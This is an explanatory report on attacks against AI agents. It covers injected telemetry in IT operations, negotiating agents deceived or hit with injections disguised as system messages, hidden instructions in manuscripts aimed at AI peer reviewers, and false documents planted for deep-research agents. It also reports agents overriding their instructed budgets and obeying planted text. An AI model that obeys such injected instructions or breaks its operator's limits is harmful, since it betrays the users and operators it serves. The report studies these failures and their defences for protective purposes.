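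Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues had similar results with their own attack. Filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the planted text, and an academic detector called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, so a company that tracked only false alarms could believe its filter was working.

AIOpsShield, the researchers' own defence, replaces text from public inputs with neutral labels before the agent reads it, whether or not the text looks like an attack. Before the agent goes into service, the defender finds the fields to replace by entering a unique marker into every public input and recording where it appears in the telemetry. A username in one of these fields might become "User 12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many errors. Human engineers keep access to the original records.

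None of the earlier attacks worked against agents with this protection. The test favoured the defence, though, because it found its fields with the same software the attack used to plant text. An attacker could still get through by finding an input the defender had missed. Pasquini and colleagues expect this to be rare, since defenders can read their own source code, but warn that some records may have too little structure for the method to work.

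The protection barely reduced the agent's success rate when there was no attack. On 12 fault-finding and repair tasks, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with the labels. It never solved five of the tasks under either condition, so a drop could only have appeared in the other seven.

AIOpsShield works because an agent can usually repair a server without reading a visitor's exact words. But an agent reviewing a library has to judge the code and documentation as the author wrote them, so more of the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do if it is deceived.

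### Whether such agents are fit for critical defence

The AI Now Institute concludes from Friendly Fire that AI agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. The advice also covers agents whose output informs security decisions, including many that can only read data.

Milanov and Khlaaf argue that the usual remedies have drawbacks. A sandbox may have flaws of its own, and they cite two that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Tighter permissions remove much of what makes an agent useful, and people who must approve every step become tired or start trusting the agent too much.

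Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts the diagnosis but not the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames setups in which one agent reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a model-based check on its actions. Separating those powers would limit the damage. Both companies' documentation supports this approach. Anthropic explains that permission settings decide whether a command runs, while isolation limits what it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises users who get too many approval requests to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

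There is a strong case for restricting agents that review code. An agent can read a library without running it, and if it needs to run something, it can use an isolated worker with no keys, as recommended for penetration-testing agents. The program in Friendly Fire could have stolen little from such a worker. It might have escaped through a flaw in the sandbox, but Milanov and Khlaaf didn't attempt this.

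Isolation helps less in IT operations, because an agent that repairs a live system needs access to that system. The operator can still limit the agent to a few approved repairs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a cloud-engineering system that combines narrow permissions with isolation. Every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. This suggests the system is reliable, but it doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attacker.

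The AI Now Institute's position is most persuasive for systems where one bad repair could endanger people, since even a read-only agent can give an engineer false advice. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies recommended similar caution in joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to the summary in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks.

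Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its evidence that they miss most dangerous commands. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people examine a whole plan more carefully than a single command, although Anthropic didn't test whether they would notice a malicious repair in a plan.

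## Negotiation against a counterparty that exploits the agent

A bargaining partner writes each message after reading the agent's last one, so it can try one argument, watch how the agent reacts and switch to another. A code library or a log file can't adapt this way, because it is finished before the agent opens it.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate large numbers of supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Most of the public evidence comes from simulated markets and one experiment in which office workers exchanged real goods.

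### Surplus and private limits

Both sides of a sale can gain when the buyer values the goods more than the seller does. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues built a test market in which a seller values each coffee bean at $4 and a buyer values it at $8. If they agree on $6, each gains $2 per bean. This gain is called *surplus*, the value of what a party gets minus the value of what it gives up. At $7, the seller's surplus is $3 and the buyer's is $1. The two always add up to $4, so the price only determines how the parties divide that amount. The seller would lose by selling below $4, and the buyer would lose by buying above $8. Negotiators call the range between those prices the *zone of possible agreement*.

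Each side normally tries to work out the other's limit while hiding its own, because a seller who knew that the buyer would go up to $8 could hold out for $7.99. The other side's offers and explanations are the main evidence of its limit, but it also chooses them to influence the estimate. Suppose a buyer writes that they can't pay more than $5. A seller's agent can't tell from the wording alone whether this is true. An agent that ignores a true claim may lose a sale worth $1 a bean, while one that believes a false claim may give up as much as $3 a bean.

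The seller's agent can still use its own limit to calculate that selling for $3 would be worse than walking away, whatever reason the buyer gives for the offer. In several experiments, agents accepted such deals anyway.

### Pressure, deception and injection

Opening low or threatening to leave is legitimate pressure, but lying about a rival offer or a spending cap is deception. Prompt injection in a negotiation usually consists of instructions to the agent disguised as a message from its operator or from the software running the negotiation.

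*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) recorded all three in bargaining games between language models. In one game, a buyer renting a computer chip for a day offered $50, then raised the offer to $55 when the seller asked for $60. In another, a player falsely claimed that it could put no more than 20 into a shared project, then later offered 40. Other players impersonated the game's officials and told the agent to ignore its instructions.

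An agent can safely disregard any order from its counterparty, who has no authority over it. But if it broke off talks over every low offer, it would miss good deals. Factual claims are the hardest to handle, because some are true and the agent often can't check them.

Wang and colleagues set these distinctions aside and count any strategy as adversarial if it reliably leaves the agent worse off. This definition suits an operator who wants to know how much an agent might lose, since a bluff and an injected instruction can cost the same amount. It is a poor way to identify misconduct, because it also covers an honest seller who bargains well.

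### Losses without any attack

An agent can lose money to a better negotiator without being manipulated. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend, and their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

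Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew about the difference. Participants exchanged the goods their agents had traded in one of the all-Opus versions, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

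Anthropic estimated, by comparing items that sold in more than one version, that an Opus agent got $2.68 more for an item as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Both differences are large relative to the market's median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals on average.

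The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of individual deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Outside an experiment, someone who sells a bike for $38 never learns that another agent would have got $65. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that nobody exploited their agent.

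Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because of higher asking prices.

Anthropic sells the stronger model, so it benefits from this result. The participants were also colleagues trading cheap goods in a friendly market. The comparison itself is strong because participants were randomly assigned to models.

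*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found more serious mistakes when agents were given firm limits. Nine older models bargained over real products such as cars and electronics. Buyers were told never to exceed a budget, and sellers were told never to go below the wholesale cost. Some agents broke these limits even though nobody was trying to make them. Buyers sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew what it was.

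Buyers with large budgets also settled for smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were told to get the lowest price they could. An operator might therefore get lower prices by giving a buyer's agent a budget below the real one, at the risk of missing some worthwhile deals.

The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model shifted the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The size of the sellers' losses is less certain because GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs.

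### What warmth and dominance achieved

Researchers at MIT compared a much wider range of negotiating styles in an online competition in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then completed 180,098 negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes the competition for a general audience.

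In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three scenarios. One was the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake. The other two, a rental contract and a job contract, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions, such as a lower rent for a longer lease.

A language model scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness about the agent's own interests). Across all the negotiations, warm agents claimed more value for themselves than cold ones, and counterpart agents reported a better impression of them.

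Warm agents did better because they reached agreement more often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals.

The participants chose their own prompts, so the competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. The friendly prompts may also have been better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

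Two of the entries show that an agent can infer little from a friendly manner. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. An agent that relaxes when its partner is sympathetic would be easy for an opponent like this to exploit.

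### An opponent that asked for the agent's limits

An entry called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to extract its opponents' private limits. According to MIT Sloan, it sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one. It falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Whenever an opponent later proposed something worse than the offer it had revealed, Inject+Voss pressed it with a question popularized by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

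In an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues ranked Inject+Voss first for the value it claimed but in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on counterparts. The competition's ranking counted both, so the entry didn't win overall. That penalty may not exist outside the competition, since a company making a single purchase can ignore the impression it leaves on the seller's software.

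The entry's author worked for a firm that provides AI negotiation to large corporations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such techniques may already influence commercial products. It is unclear how well the attack would work on those products, because every agent in the competition ran on the same model with the same settings.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Its prompt also contained safeguards to stop opponents from reading this plan. In the earlier analysis, it reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. This is encouraging for defenders because NegoMate protected its private information without becoming hard to deal with. But the competition didn't test the safeguards separately from the preparation.

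### Manipulation in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how models differ than the MIT competition, in which all the agents used one model. It describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. One version of the market contained Mexican restaurants and another building contractors.

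The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text into their descriptions. Three versions used persuasion familiar from advertising: false credentials, invented customer reviews, and warnings that rivals were dangerous. Two versions used prompt injection. The basic one was an instruction to agents to choose the business. The stronger one was written as an emergency notice, with false accusations against rivals and an instruction not to contact them.

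| Customer's model | False credentials, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Stronger version partly worked in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially after false credentials or reviews | Often redirected all payments |
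| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false credentials or reviews | Often redirected all payments |

Manipulative businesses usually averaged less than one payment out of a possible three from the three models that resisted best. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash under the stronger injection, where they averaged 1.6. Bansal and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, but it completed so few purchases overall that its low figures aren't evidence of resistance.

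All the models had another weakness that a business could exploit without lying. They accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third, so a business facing such an agent gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time under some conditions.

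This habit may also explain why more choice often hurt the customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% for GPT-5, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents given long lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer.

### Arguments that nobody had trained against

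Bansal and colleagues wrote their manipulative texts by hand, so they tested only tricks that people had thought of. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues, including some of the same Microsoft researchers, reported a search for stranger tricks in the coffee-bean market. They had a language model read about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to business, and turn each into roughly a dozen bargaining strategies. The resulting 30,000 strategies included citing an invented treaty that capped the price of coffee and claiming that a payment program could not go above a certain amount.

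A GPT-5 buyer used these strategies against sellers running on three models. Huang and colleagues counted any sale below $4 a bean as a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

When GPT-5 played both sides without any special strategy, none of 1,000 negotiations ended in a loss. A loss rate of 0.5% would have produced about five, so the strategies probably affected GPT-5. The article gives no baseline for the other two sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of a model that had resisted most of the earlier manipulation but still made some losing deals here. The published results don't include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted best, as a seller.

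The rates for the two stronger models are low, and the title's claim that the strategies "break" agents overstates them. But the rates are averages over a huge pool of untested ideas, and a real adversary would reuse the few that worked. The article doesn't report how often a successful strategy works a second time. It also counts only outright losses, so it treats a sale at $4.10 as a good outcome even though the seller keeps only 10 cents of the $4 surplus on each bean.

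Huang and colleagues think the strange arguments worked because they were unlike anything in the models' safety training. Developers train models against manipulation that fools people, and few people would believe in a coffee treaty. When the buyer tried standard tactics, such as extreme opening offers or appeals to authority, the models didn't give in and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the article gives no loss rate for standard tactics tested at the same scale. Some of the losses might come from the number of approaches tried.

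### An opponent improved by its own profit

Wang and colleagues also kept the strategies that worked. They began with an opponent running on GPT-5.2 and instructed only to maximise its own payoff. Over five rounds, a search program wrote variations of these instructions, played each one against the agent under test and kept those that earned the most on average. The program received only the opponent's profit as feedback, so nobody had to define an attack or label messages as manipulative.

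The search kept each agent fixed and produced a separate improved opponent for it. This makes the improved opponent an adaptive attacker, unlike the businesses in Magentic Marketplace, whose texts were the same for every model. Wang and colleagues compared the original opponent with the improved one over 20 games each.

The main test was a version of the ultimatum game. Two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100, and each has a private cost of 30. If the players receive *u*₁ and *u*₂, their surpluses are *s*₁ = *u*₁ − 30 and *s*₂ = *u*₂ − 30. Because the shares add up to 100, the surpluses from any deal add up to 40:

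*s*₁ + *s*₂ = 100 − 30 − 30 = 40

An even split of the 100 gives each player 50, a surplus of 20 after its cost of 30. Both get 0 if they don't agree, so an agent should refuse any share below 30. If the opponent's surplus is 65, the opponent took 95 and the agent received 5. The agent lost 25, when it could have lost nothing by walking away.

| Agent's model | Original opponent's average surplus | Improved opponent's average surplus | 95% interval for the improved opponent |
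|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 65.0 to 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 63.8 to 65.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 57.5 to 58.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 50.6 to 59.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 41.0 to 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 25.3 to 52.9 |

Wang and colleagues say the intervals are for the increase in surplus, but the numbers fit the improved opponent's surplus. The increase for MiniMax-M2.5, for example, was 36.35, which is far outside the printed interval.

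All six agents got close to an even split against the original opponent. The first five lost money on average against the improved one, because they gave up more than the whole joint surplus of 40. GPT-OSS-120B appears to have accepted a share of 5 in every game.

GPT-5.2 averaged a loss of 13.10, although it looks safer because its opponent averaged less than 40. The two averages add up to 26 instead of 40, so some games ended without a deal. If both averages cover the same 20 games, 13 of them ended in a deal, and GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 per deal. It walked away more often than the others, but when it agreed, it accepted worse terms than MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.6.

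The improved opponents also earned more from every model in three other games: an auction, a sale and a shared project. In the shared project, each player valued the project at 70, and the two had to contribute 100 between them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in every game, losing 30 each time. In the sale, GPT-5.2's opponent took an average of 36.75 of the joint surplus of 40.

### What the improved opponents wrote

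Wang and colleagues grouped the opponents' messages and concluded that the opponents relied mainly on negotiation tactics, such as urgency and invented constraints, rather than on prompt injection. Their examples cast doubt on this conclusion, because three of the six groups in the ultimatum game include messages that tell the agent to ignore other instructions. The researchers don't report how much profit came from each group, so the relative importance of injection is unclear.

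Many messages claimed that the negotiation was a test and that the agent would score better by agreeing quickly. The games really were tests, with little context beyond the rules, so the agents may have found this easier to believe than they would in a real purchase. The loss rates might be lower in a commercial setting, although a real counterparty could invent claims better suited to that setting.

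Other messages made false claims about the game itself. One opponent claimed that the screen showed the two players' shares the wrong way round, so that an offer of 5 to the agent was really an offer of 95. The software that runs the negotiation records which share belongs to whom, but an agent can't tell whether the claim is true by reading the message more carefully.

### Rules drawn from lost games

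To improve the agents, Wang and colleagues also gave the games in which an agent had ended with a loss to the agent's own model, which wrote a short list of the mistakes and how to avoid them. They added this list to the agent's prompt, changed nothing else, and had the agents play the ultimatum game again against the same improved opponents.

| Agent's model | Average surplus without the rules | Average surplus with the rules |
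|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

The rules stopped the agents from accepting absurd deals but didn't make them good negotiators. All six agents went from a loss to a gain, but for five of them, most of the improvement came from no longer losing money, which an agent could also achieve by refusing every offer and scoring 0. GPT-OSS-120B improved by 32 points, and 25 of those only brought it up to zero. Even the best result, 9.30 for GPT-5.2, is less than half of what an even split would give.

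The rules also helped in the other games. Average results became positive in the sale and the shared project. In the auction, where both players valued the item at 30, the opponents no longer won it for 5 or less.

These figures are for opponents that had not adapted to the rules. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues ran the search again against the improved agents. Most agents still did well, but a minority needed further rounds of rules. The paper gives no numbers for these tests. It suggests training the models themselves against opponents that keep improving.

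The paper also reports no games between the improved agents and ordinary opponents. Rules written entirely from lost games might make an agent refuse reasonable offers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues saw a similar problem when they warned an attacking agent about planted text and the agent began rejecting nearly all harmless material too.

### A limit that the model cannot override

An operator can prevent the worst of these losses without recognising manipulation. Ordinary software can compare each proposed deal with the operator's limit and block any deal that violates it, however the counterparty has persuaded the model. This applies the principle from penetration testing that the model should not decide when to enforce a policy. Writing the limit into the prompt is weaker, as Zhu and colleagues found when agents exceeded the budgets in their instructions.

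Such a check would have blocked every losing deal in the ultimatum game and the coffee market, because simple arithmetic is enough to identify a loss in both. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report testing one. It would be harder to build for a contract with many terms, since the operator would first have to value each term.

A fixed limit does not prevent deals that are acceptable but poor. Haiku's sellers in Project Deal could get a low price that was still better than no sale, and an agent that reveals its best and final offer can lose nearly all of its surplus without crossing its limit. Competition between sellers is a better protection against such deals, provided the agent compares their offers. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive but showed almost no preference for any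 position in a list of search results. An operator could therefore try having the software hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them to the agent together.

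## Research agents and the papers, data and models they examine

Most of what scientists study, such as molecules and stars, can't be an adversary because it doesn't adapt to the person measuring it. But a research agent rarely observes nature directly. It reads papers that people wrote and analyses data that people supplied, and any of those people may want it to reach a particular conclusion. Some subjects of research can also respond to the investigator. An AI model under examination, for example, may give misleading answers to the examiner's questions.

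Peer review is the best-documented case. A manuscript's authors write everything the reviewer reads and have a strong interest in the verdict. If the reviewer gives the manuscript to a language model, the authors are in much the same position as malware authors, because they seldom know which model will read their text.

### Instructions hidden in 18 manuscripts

On 1 July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper. The researchers hid the instructions in white text or tiny fonts, which people don't notice but a model can read.

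Ten of the manuscripts contained instructions for the model to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The remaining three contained an outline for the whole review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Such an outline is probably more dangerous than a plain request for praise, because a review with a few small complaints looks more credible.

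Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers. A search like this finds only examples that match its wording, so 18 is a minimum.

The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the method to a social media post and a research paper from late 2024, both written to expose the weakness.

One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, but another defended the hidden text as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to a model, and by this argument the text was a trap for reviewers who broke that rule.

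Lin replies that a genuine honeypot would not benefit the person who set it. It could instruct the model to review a different paper, for example, which would expose the reviewer. All 18 manuscripts instead contained instructions that favoured their authors. Lin adds that the honeypot defence lets authors keep a good review if nobody notices the instructions and call them a test if somebody does.

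This reply is convincing. A request for praise is also a poor way to detect AI-written reviews, since human reviewers sometimes write glowing reviews too. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejects the defence for a different reason. Its ethics statement, which Nair quotes in an article for the company Enago, compares the practice to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe commits misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

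The practice continued after the 2025 reports. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper in November 2026 whose authors had confirmed inserting instructions for an AI reviewer. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found the text inside a figure in the preprint, in letters the same colour as the graph. He told Retraction Watch that the journal's version didn't contain it (*‘Give this paper a good review’*, 2026). Checking only published versions would therefore miss some attempts.

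### How much hidden text changed the reviews

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested hidden text on four models that were widely available in mid-2025. They imagined a reviewer who wants to be fair but has no time, so uploads the manuscript to a chatbot and copies much of the answer into the review form. To make the prompts realistic, they asked researchers at European universities what they would type. Four people replied with prompts of about 130 to more than 1,000 words, and the experiments used all four prompts.

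The researchers hid three kinds of text in papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected. The first, which had two versions, asked for a favourable review. The second asked the model to leave a mark proving that a model had read the file, either unusual characters that look normal on the page or a mention of an irrelevant theorem. The third was meant to trigger a refusal.

In the main test, GPT-4o reviewed 26 papers ten times for each combination of hidden text and request, for a total of 5,200 reviews. The tests of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used only two papers.

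| Result | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating without hidden text | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| Average rating, first request for a favourable review | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| Average rating, second request for a favourable review | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Reviews containing the unusual characters | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Reviews mentioning the irrelevant theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
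| Attempts in which the trigger prevented a review | 100% | 100% | 35% |

Collu and colleagues tried only the refusal trigger on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 because it allowed few uploads. Dozens of variants failed before the researchers found one that worked in all 40 attempts.

Even without hidden text, GPT-4o gave these rejected papers nearly 8 out of 10. That is as worrying as the increases, because a reviewer who relied on it would probably have praised the papers anyway. The hidden text affected o3 more, raising its average by about three points from a lower start, though two papers are a small sample.

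The instructions that real authors had used were much less effective. When Collu and colleagues put five of them into two papers, GPT-4o's ratings did not measurably change. The researchers suspect that these instructions failed partly because they conflicted with the reviewer's request, whereas their own text read like an additional preference from the reviewer.

Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* reached a different result with a broader range of models. Very simple hidden instructions were highly effective, producing acceptance scores of up to 100%. But many of the models also favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time without hidden text, so an instruction could add little. In both studies, models were too generous as reviewers. Whether a crude instruction works seems to depend on the model and on what the reviewer asks for. In Lin's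 own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly requested criticism.

Conferences have begun to ban such text, and Keuper notes that ICLR's 2026 rules explicitly forbid it. Enforcing a ban is harder. Lin recommends that submission systems screen manuscripts automatically, but when Collu and colleagues disguised the wording of one of their texts, it still worked in 79% of attempts, down from 93%. A stronger defence is to convert images of the pages back into text, so that the model receives only what a person would see. Collu and colleagues expect this to defeat hidden text, but also to introduce some reading errors and lose information from figures.

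### A better score from a rewritten abstract

Removing hidden text doesn't stop an author from influencing an AI reviewer through the visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) used software to reword the abstracts of papers without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of attempts, and in more than half the cases where the model had first recommended rejection. On a 10-point scale, it raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT 5.4 Mini.

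Rewriting a ten-page paper cost about $1 and took five minutes, and the author didn't need to know which model would review it. The rewriting also raised the soundness scores that the models gave, although the methods and results hadn't changed.

These increases are smaller than some of those from hidden text, but they may be harder to prevent. A journal that bans concealed instructions still can't sensibly ban authors from polishing an abstract, and Gal found the changes hard to tell from ordinary editing. The more useful remedy is for operators to test whether a reviewing model scores the same paper differently when only the wording changes, and to give its scores little weight if it does.

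An author can also invent the research itself. *BadScientist* (2025) describes an agent that fabricates papers without running experiments or collecting data, and a second agent that reviews them. The reviewing agent sees only the paper and can't rerun the work. It can look for results that contradict each other, but it can't directly check whether anyone did the experiment. Human reviewers usually have the same limitation, so careful reading alone won't solve this problem for either.

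### ICML hides its own instructions

In 2026, conference organisers themselves started hiding text in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used a language model without permission. ICML, which received 24,661 submissions that year, assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban.

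*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for violations. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction for any model reading the file to use both in its review. A person might use one of the phrases by chance but would almost never use the right pair. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that there would be even one false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. Someone also checked each match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

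The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their *reciprocal reviewers* had broken the rule. Reciprocal reviewers are authors who must review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. Kim and colleagues link the 497 rejections to 398 of these reviewers.

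This was a honeypot by Lin's standard, because the random phrases did not improve an author's chances. It was also reliable, in that a flagged review almost certainly involved a model.

However, the check missed most violations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it catches only careless reviewers who upload the file and copy the answer, and that the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, while the check flagged about 1.5% of reviews. The gap is large, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey counted people rather than reviews and excluded those already caught.

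In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using a model in at least one way the policy prohibited, such as asking it to assess a paper's quality, list its weaknesses or write the review. A dishonest author might influence reviews produced this way.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers to the two policies. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were almost identical, so allowing limited use of models had little effect on acceptance. But the experiment compared policies for ordinary manuscripts and doesn't show what would happen if many authors wrote for the model.

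The organisers' preparations also provide more recent evidence that models follow hidden text. In tests shortly before the January 2026 submission deadline, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. This instruction was harmless, and models might be less likely to follow one that asked for a high score.

Any improvement in models' resistance to hidden text would help protect honest reviewers from dishonest authors, but it would also make it harder for the organisers to detect reviewers who broke the rules.

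### Why reviewers objected

NeurIPS, another leading conference, used hidden instructions in the same year. It bans reviewers from uploading manuscripts to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers complained publicly.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which made the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He dropped his objection to the paper after finding similar text in a second one and reading a discussion among other reviewers. Auer fears that some authors may have lost out because their reviewers never learned where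 the text came from.

The NeurIPS committee says it tells any reviewer who notices the text not to penalise the paper, but that helps only if the reviewer asks. The organisers could warn every reviewer in advance, which would also alert the people they want to catch. ICML's experience suggests this might do little harm, since its method was widely known and still caught 506 people.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She called hidden text a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. The phrases The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS are ordinary ones that a person might well write, so matching them would be weaker evidence than matching ICML's random pairs. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the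 method less effective.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless, copied reviews. Shah has an obvious interest in the method's success, and the complaints on social media don't measure reviewers' opinion either. There seems to be no public count yet of the people NeurIPS caught.

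### Research agents given false documents

Reviewing starts from a single manuscript, whereas a *deep research* agent takes a question, gathers sources over many steps and writes a report. An adversary can mislead the agent by placing a document where it will search. Public evidence on such attacks is still limited, but one test from July 2026 addresses them directly.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, as well as Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers wrote documents that supported false conclusions, checked by hand that the conclusions were false, and varied how authoritative the documents looked and what kind of source they imitated. They counted a failure only when the agent's final report endorsed the false conclusion, not when it mentioned the claim and rejected it.

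When the researchers had several models assess the documents, the models consistently classified them as misleading. The agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation, which suggests that lack of knowledge is often not the cause. A model asked to judge one document looks for faults, while an agent partway through a report may be looking mainly for usable material.

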